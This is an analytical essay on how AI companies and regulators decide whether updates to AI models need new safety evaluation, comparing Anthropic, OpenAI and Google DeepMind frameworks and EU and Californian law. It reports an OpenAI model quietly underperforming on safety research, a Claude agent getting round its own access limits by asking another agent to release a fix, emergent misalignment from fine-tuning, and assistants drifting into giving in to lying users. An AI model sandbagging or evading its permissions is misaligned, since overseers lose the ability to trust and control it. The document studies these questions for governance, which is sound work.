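The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates, so this one would probably not be a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act. But Systems B and C now receive risk scores that follow a different pattern from the scores their makers used to test them.

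Suppose an update to System A corrects its risk estimate for an 80-year-old patient from 12% to 8%, and the hospital treats anything above 10% as high. System C then sounds an alarm only after a larger change in the patient's vital signs, and System D may suggest sending the patient home earlier. The old overestimate may have been protecting elderly patients whose condition C is slow to detect. System A's vendor has classified its update correctly, and the vendors of B, C and D have no change to classify.

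The hospital is best placed to test the four systems together, but it can only do this if it knows about the update. European air traffic providers must tell other providers when a change affects them. A similar duty for AI vendors would help the hospital, but it would not settle who has to act. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that tools can already detect shifts in a model's output, but that detection alone is not governance. If the hospital's monitoring shows that C is sounding fewer alarms, someone still needs the authority to restore A's old version or suspend C.

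### A model that never stops changing

Change control requires two versions to compare. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before testing and releasing it, and the weights stay the same until the next update. Under continual learning, however, the weights keep changing while people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, although nobody has proposed a change.

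Such an assistant could gradually lose its safeguards without anyone attacking it. Suppose it refuses to explain a software vulnerability, and users object that they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth and are pleased when it gives in. Over thousands of conversations, it learns to give in more readily, including to people who are lying.

Continual learning is an extreme case of the pump whose chance of failure rose by 4% at a time, because each adjustment is far too small to review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far the model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again when it goes further. This is like comparing each modified pump with the original. Someone still has to decide how to measure the drift, and a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The group also suggests logging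 what the model learns, and keeping the parts that hold its safeguards separate from the parts that learn. In January 2026 it considered none of these ideas fully developed, and thought that continual learning in the most advanced models was still some way off.

### Letting a test suite decide

If people can't predict what a change will do, a company could run a short set of automatic tests on every change and use the results to classify it. The tests run on the altered system itself, so a reassuring description of the change doesn't affect the result. They also take little enough effort to run on edits that nobody would otherwise examine. Replaying a few dozen ordinary questions would almost certainly have exposed Grok's repeated references to South Africa in May 2025.

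But tests can reveal only the behaviour they cover. Testing Grok with single questions might have missed the July problem, which depended on other people's posts in the same thread. OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy because none measured it. Domingues and colleagues ran the original eight questions about emergent misalignment on all their fine-tuned models. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on one set of wrong mathematics answers both scored zero on average, but fuller tests showed more discrimination in the first group and more deception in the second. The eight questions tracked the overall amount of misalignment well but were a poor guide to which behaviour had changed, especially for deception.

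Adding test questions helps, but a developer can't easily predict what they should cover. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single measurement, such as the new model's confidence, identified the answers an update had made worse on every task, though different measurements worked for different tasks. *RADE* recommends supplementing the fixed set of questions with a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

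Rare behaviour is also likely to escape a short test. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in the 40 scenarios that Li and colleagues used, but they calculate that this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8%. Suppose a new prompt makes a chatbot give dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. The chance that 500 test conversations include no such advice is

0.999^500 = 61%

With a million conversations a day, the chatbot would then give dangerous advice about 1,000 times a day.

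Chance differences in training also make a change's effects hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues trained one model repeatedly with the same data and settings, and the share of unsafe requests it complied with ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the random seed. A company that tests a trial run and then retrains the model for release has therefore not tested the released model, which may behave differently.

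Developers can sometimes detect a problem earlier by measuring a model's internal activity than by asking it questions. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of the training examples bad, the "toxic persona" pattern became more active while the misalignment score was still zero. But they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and a company checking a new update usually doesn't.

These limits matter less if a passed test only has to lower the odds. Suppose 5% of the medical-advice company's prompt edits are safety-relevant, and its test suite flags 60% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 edits, 50 are safety-relevant and the suite passes 20 of them, along with 855 harmless ones. The chance that an edit matters after it has passed is

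20 / (20 + 855) = 2.3%

That is less than half the original 5%, but still above the company's threshold of just under 1% for sending an edit to review. The company should still review edits that pass, unless it has other reasons to think they are harmless, as with a corrected spelling mistake. The suite would have to catch about 83% of safety-relevant edits before a pass alone justified skipping review. Until a company knows that its tests are that good, it is safer to move a change into a higher class when it fails a test, but not into a lower class when it passes.

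Automatic testing also leaves most of the judgement to people, who have to choose the questions, the baseline, the pass mark and the scoring method, which is often another AI model. These choices can change the result. In the Gemma study, counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack would have overstated the harm at least twofold. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which measured the security of AI-written code, found that Google's newest models had significantly narrowed the gap between working code and secure code when researchers took 50 samples per task, but not when they took one.

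Setting the tests in advance, as some AI companies do in their written policies, lets people argue about the pass mark before they know which product it will delay. But a bad test misclassifies every change of the same kind, as CrowdStrike's checker could have done with any file that used the 21st field. The test suite therefore needs its own change control. If the product manager who wants shorter answers can also delete the question about chest pain, the manager still decides how to classify the edit.

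## Who classifies updates inside AI companies?

AI companies classify their own updates under safety frameworks they also write. Under these frameworks, a few senior people decide most hard cases. The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats. Neither would apply to the medical-advice company's prompt edit or to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The companies deal with lesser harms through other policies and ordinary product tests.

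### Anthropic: from fixed intervals to judgement

Anthropic used to have a partly numerical trigger for comprehensive assessments. From October 2024, its policy called for one after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

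A trigger like this is hard to dispute because anyone with the figures can calculate whether a change meets it. But it measures what goes into a model, and a change that uses almost no computation can still have large effects, as the three restored lines in Grok's prompt did.

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 no longer includes the fourfold rule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "that we determine is" significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, so a slow decision delays the deadline. The policy does not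 give a numerical threshold for "significantly".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The current officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision after it is made. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

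Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member. This works best for clear breaches, such as a missing report. If an employee thinks a new model is significantly more capable but management has determined that it is not, a breach is harder to allege, because the policy leaves that determination to the company. The employee can still object while Anthropic collects internal feedback on a Risk Report. The chief executive and the officer receive that feedback before they decide, and the board and the trust receive it afterwards.

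If Anthropic decides that a released model needs no separate analysis, outsiders can still read about the model in the next Risk Report. If it makes the same decision about an internal model, the report may not cover that model at all.

### OpenAI: a plausible chance of crossing a threshold

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks its existing safeguards reports do not address. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI lists examples of what the framework covers:

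- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any AI agent, including one used only inside the company, that substantially extends what such systems can do;
- a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if earlier reports on the model no longer fit;
- a small update, or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one), if its capabilities have risen by an "unexpectedly significant" amount.

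The version dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. The version has no trigger based on computation or elapsed time.

OpenAI's framework requires automated capability tests for every covered model, but it covers an incremental update only if the update's capabilities have risen unexpectedly. Someone therefore has to notice the rise before the framework requires the tests that would measure it. OpenAI may well test most updates anyway. Its framework calls for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, but does not commit the company to running them on every update.

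Under a footnote in the framework, a distilled, fine-tuned or quantised copy of a model that fell below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that the copy has become significantly more capable. This is sensible for the framework's own purposes, since compressing a model rarely makes it better at designing weapons. But the same rule would work poorly for deciding whether a copy still refuses dangerous requests, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

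In ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, is responsible for "making the final determination" of whether the framework covers a model. This helps only if someone recognises that the case is ambiguous. The same limitation applies to European aircraft designers, who should ask the regulator about doubtful cases. The group also recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's top management can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

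Any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework or how OpenAI applies it. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation on its capability level. This summary may not exist if a product team never referred the update to the group.

OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but it does not promise to announce when an update falls outside the framework. It has, however, announced a decision that a model fell within it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

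### How Google DeepMind compares

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, deals with updates more directly. The company assesses a frontier model before its first release, and assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's test is similar, but it compares a new model with all those the company has publicly analysed, not just with earlier versions of the same model. Google DeepMind's original 2024 framework also aimed to assess models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

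| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every three to six months; in between, a released model "that we determine is" significantly more capable, or an internal model that could pose significantly greater risk | "A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards reports do not address | First release of a frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
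| Who judges | The company; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | The company; in ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group makes "the final determination" | The company |
| Who can overrule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on risk and release | Management can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards; a board committee oversees | Internal safety councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |
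| Staff dissent | Anonymous reports of breaches; feedback on each Risk Report | Concerns policy; summaries of results on request | No channel set out in the framework |
| Do outsiders learn of a "no"? | Usually within months for a released model; not necessarily for an internal one | Not necessarily; OpenAI publishes results for "major deployments" | Not necessarily |

All three companies compare an update with earlier models to decide whether it gets a new evaluation. EASA approves aircraft designers in advance as competent to classify changes, but no regulator does this for these AI companies.

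### Two OpenAI models without their own cards

When OpenAI releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's safety tests and their results. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April, the day after the release. It gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models, but its list of what it covers does not define the term.

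OpenAI argued the following month that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3 and did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model. This is a good reason to expect GPT-4.1 would not cross a new capability threshold. It is a weaker reason not to publish a system card, because a less capable model can still be easier to misuse or less honest, and readers also look for evidence about that in a system card.

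In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, again without a separate card. The argument about GPT-4.1 did not apply, because Pro was the stronger version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI had treated such versions as settings of an existing model. When it released o3-pro in June 2025, for example, it referred users to the card for o3 because the two shared an underlying model.

The objection is that a card based on tests of the standard version does not establish what Pro can do. A Pro version typically does more computation per answer, for instance by working on a problem several times in parallel. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts and can recognise a successful one, its chance of success is

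1 − 0.7^8 = 94%

The weights are identical, but a test that allowed only one attempt would badly understate the danger. In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5's Pro setting separately on biology because the extra computation could raise its scores.

OpenAI's framework could have resolved the dispute, because it calls for capability tests that use "the highest-capability tier of system settings". If OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with as much computation as Pro uses and reported the results in the GPT-5.4 card, a second card would have added little about dangerous capabilities. If it tested only the standard version, the card described a weaker product than the Pro version on sale. Critics were right to want a public answer, but a sentence in the existing card stating which settings OpenAI had tested would have been enough. The framework contains no specific rule for Pro versions, and OpenAI reaffirmed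 it two months after the release.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's most closely watched classification of 2026 concerned the speed of its own research. Its policy sets an important threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, where automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. If capabilities normally grow each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate means two such increases in a year, or 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

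In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold, but METR's Ajeya Cotra read the evidence as showing that they had.

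More data would not necessarily have settled it. METR's broader study, based on about 11 weeks of access and interviews with staff, estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, competent people can disagree about whether the same company is above or below a threshold of two.

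On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It disclosed this in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market flotation, and Zinner found no separate announcement. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It had admitted in an earlier amendment that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Anthropic had already told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's review may not have changed its mind.

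It is sensible to base the decision on expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, but this makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic had some of its forecasts for future models removed from METR's published assessment, explaining that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help competitors. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

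The threshold also affects who reviews Anthropic's work. The company must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold. If it concludes that no model has, no external review is required unless the trust requests one. Anthropic invited METR in anyway, and without that invitation the public would not have known how close the decision was. Similarly, a European railway company does not need an independent assessor if it decides that a change is not significant.

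A company can also change a model's class by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant attackers but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old one.

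Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, which may be true. The board must approve such revisions after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company can rewrite the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust".

### Letting AI sort the changes

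AI now does some of this sorting, at least for software. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. People could not read that much code closely, so Anthropic uses Claude at two points.

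Claude first assesses a project's security risk before anyone writes the code, by reading the design document and looking up related systems and past decisions. If Claude rates the launch as low enough risk, the team may approve its own project. Claude is then the first classifier, and its rating determines whether a security specialist has to approve the launch.

Several AI agents then review each proposed change to the code, each looking for a different kind of problem. Anthropic has graded its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical parts. In the rest of the code, agents can approve a change, and people later check a sample of these approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where it only posts comments for people to approve, and the security team tests it by trying to slip malicious changes past it.

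This scheme depends on accurate risk grades, much as CrowdStrike's depended on the distinction between code and content. If someone grades a component's risk too low, agents may approve every change to it without a person checking first.

There is little evidence about how accurate the AI reviewers are. Anthropic estimates that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its consumer website. That is a real improvement, because those bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time and were probably harder to spot than average, but about two-thirds would still have been missed. Clinton also reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this measures how often the reviewers comment, not how many problems they miss.

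Suppose an AI reviewer replaced the medical-advice company's test suite in the earlier example, and caught a third of the safety-relevant prompt edits instead of 60%. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance that an edit matters after passing would rise from 2.3% to

33 / (33 + 855) = 3.7%

That is only slightly below the 5% for unsorted edits. Prompt edits differ from software bugs, so an AI reviewer might do much better or worse on them. The company would have to measure the reviewer's accuracy on prompt edits before relying on a pass.

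Customers of these tools report good results. Intercom, a software company, automatically approves 19% of its code changes. Clinton reports that Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This is some evidence that automatic approval need not make a service less reliable, but it is weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes, which may never cause downtime.

Anthropic has also used Claude to sort the evidence after a failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters and the logging of suspicious traffic on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic missed the problem in its February 2026 Risk Report because it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so it later raised its risk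 rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search required a model because no team of people could have read 133 million exchanges. But any misuse the model missed would be in the transcripts it did not flag, and checking a random sample of those would have given some idea of how much it missed.

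Models can also criticise a company's judgement. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 whether the draft August Risk Report misrepresented or omitted anything, and gave it access to internal documents, messages and code, much more than most outside reviewers get. After 24 minutes, Claude judged the section it had reviewed largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them in full. Claude also noted that it had a conflict of interest, because it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

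That conflict matters most when a model helps classify updates to itself or its successors. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, which is a reason not to let a model alone judge changes to its successors. Even a model that isn't reluctant to do such research can get around a restriction. After an upgrade at Anthropic, a Claude agent that could investigate faults but not change code asked another Claude agent, which could change code, to release a fix. A human reviewer stopped the fix. Anthropic concluded that it should restrict what each agent can access, including other agents, rather than rely on the agent's instructions.

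## What does AI law say about who decides?

Under most AI laws, the company that changes a system is the first to decide whether the change matters. The laws differ more in who can correct that decision. European authorities can overrule some of these decisions. California lets large developers set their own criteria for which updates are important, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can agree with a manufacturer in advance on which updates need no new submission.

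The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its heaviest duties apply to two kinds of "high-risk" systems. Some are regulated products, or safety components of them, that need an outside assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. The others have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, so nobody yet knows how authorities will enforce them.

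### Substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The assessed version is the baseline for later changes.

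Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it also does one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

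Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, a change does not count as substantial under the article if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits the provider originally assessed. The coding assistant in the earlier example, which learned to give in to users' objections, would lose this exemption once its behavior went beyond those limits.

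A provider therefore has a reason to plan for as many changes as it can. Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice, and illustrates it with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

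- The retailer uses the same system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

A broad initial assessment could cover all four. That would be reasonable if someone independent had checked the system's behaviour across the whole range, but the law doesn't require an independent check for most listed uses. Under Article 43(2), providers assess these systems themselves, without a notified body (an outside organisation that the authorities have designated to assess products). The exception is biometrics, where a notified body may be involved. The provider of a recruitment system therefore writes the plan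 for future changes, accepts it, and later decides whether a change fits it. If the provider concludes that a change is substantial, it also carries out the new assessment.

When a notified body has certified a biometric system, Annex VII requires the provider to tell it about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment, but the provider still judges which changes could have such an effect.

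The criterion is vague. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission includes them in its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop several sets of AI Act guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The guidelines on substantial modification were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and there has been no sign of them since. Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would show what compliance involves. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

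Schnurr suggests that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not count, as European guidance on medical software already does. He also proposes a typology of changes that may alter a system's risks, including revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, replaced safety filters and new arrangements for human oversight. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other companies gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, and would benefit from predictable rules. But a public list would also help regulators, because a provider could no longer claim that it had honestly read a vague phrase differently.

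Schnurr points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This reduces the work that follows from calling a change substantial, and so weakens the incentive to call it routine.

How a change is classified can determine whether the high-risk rules apply to an older system at all. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A recruitment company that releases its product in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk requirements for years by treating each later update as insignificant. It has a stronger incentive to do so than a company whose system is already under the Act, because classifying one update as significant would make every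 requirement apply at once.

### Modifying someone else's system

Under Article 25, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, or puts its own name on a high-risk system. The original company then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

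This sensibly puts responsibility on the party that chose the change. But the customer is also the first to decide whether its change is a substantial modification. If it says yes, it becomes a regulated manufacturer instead of just a software buyer. A hospital or retailer may have no staff who could carry out a conformity assessment, so it has a strong reason to see its change as configuration.

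General-purpose assistants make the decision harder, because there is often no assessed baseline to compare a change against. Schnurr contrasts two companies that license the same chatbot. One builds a tool on it that filters job applicants, and clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The other gives the chatbot to all its employees, and some people in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The chatbot may then have acquired a high-risk use without anyone at the company proposing a change. Treating every such company as a provider would burden a great many businesses for ordinary office work, but treating none as providers would let a company avoid the Act's rules by never formally deciding to use the chatbot for recruitment.

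### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even if the EU AI Act lists its use as high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves the result of work a person has already finished, it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or it only prepares for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

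Suppose a company sells a tool that puts job applications into a standard format for a recruiter to read. The company could reasonably treat the tool as exempt because its work is preparatory. If an update then adds a score for each applicant's suitability, the tool probably profiles people and is no longer exempt. The company is the first to judge whether the update ends the exemption, and its engineers may see the score as just another field.

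The provider must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and give them to the authorities on request. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration to save companies work. The European Parliament and Council kept it because they considered it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they reduced the information required. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry goes into a section the public cannot see.

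They were right to keep it. Like the notifications that European air traffic authorities receive, the database gives an authority a list of decisions to check, and it lets the authority compare similar products whose providers reached different conclusions. A competitor or a trade union can also look up a public entry and complain. But while the database covers findings that a system is not high-risk, the provider of a high-risk system does not have to register a decision that a later change was insubstantial, so authorities have no such list for updates.

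Article 80 sets out how an authority overrules a provider's finding that its system is not high-risk. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, must first have "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. It then evaluates the classification using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it disagrees with the provider, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can then restrict or withdraw the product.

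The authority must also fine a provider that misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. On this wording, a provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time apparently pays no fine for the mistake. This is fair to careful companies, but it also means that a company risks little by classifying a doubtful system as "not high-risk". Unless the authority can prove that the company meant to circumvent the requirements, the worst likely result is that the company must do later what it would otherwise have done at the start. Intent will be hard to prove where, as at Nihon Kohden, the paperwork would look the same whether or not the mistake was honest.

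Article 80 does not mention decisions about substantial modification. An authority that doubts such a decision can use its general power under Article 79 to investigate the system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. It can then order the system corrected, withdrawn or recalled within at most 15 working days. But the authority needs evidence of risk before it can investigate, and the review that the provider skipped might have been the only source of that evidence.

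The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, normally has exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and should hear within four months whether it will.

The Commission has drafted guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing them, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption in Article 6(3) could be narrower than many providers expect. If so, some companies that now consider their systems exempt will have to treat them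 as high-risk, even though the systems haven't changed.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and these have applied since August 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a number. They assume a significant change if

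C_modification > C_original / 3

where C is the computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The modifier's duties cover only the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present, but more in future.

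Like Anthropic's old computation trigger, this test takes little judgement to apply but would miss most of the surprising changes described earlier. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text it processes. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and another company fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The fine-tuning uses 3 million tokens, and so about one five-millionth of the original computation. The company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o recommend violence. The test is better at identifying companies that have in effect built a new model than changes that matter for safety.

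When the original developer updates its own model, the Commission's guidelines normally treat the result as the same model. For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice covers such updates. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. A developer that signs it sends the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold. Further training, new tools or more computation per answer could all have this effect. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

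The Code allows less scrutiny for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process. The developer may claim this if three conditions hold:

1. It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause large-scale harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests of capability, apart from negligible differences.
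3. It knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions does not need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. The conditions are better than a capability test alone because the third would cover a new version that is no more capable than the old one but more willing to help an attacker. But the developer applies the conditions itself and only has to be unaware of any such difference, and it will know of fewer differences if it tests less.

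According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a company gives ownership and assurance to different people, someone who did not classify an update can check its classification.

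The Commission has more power over general-purpose models than over most other AI. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which puts it in a stricter class, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also test models and order changes. It has been able to fine their providers since August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. When a model is updated, however, the developer still decides first whether the change is safety-relevant.

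### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

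A large developer in California therefore both writes the criterion and applies it. The wording matters in the dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without a separate system card. The law required a published report on Pro if the model used enough training computation to be covered and Pro counted as a substantially modified version, but not if Pro was only a setting of the same model.

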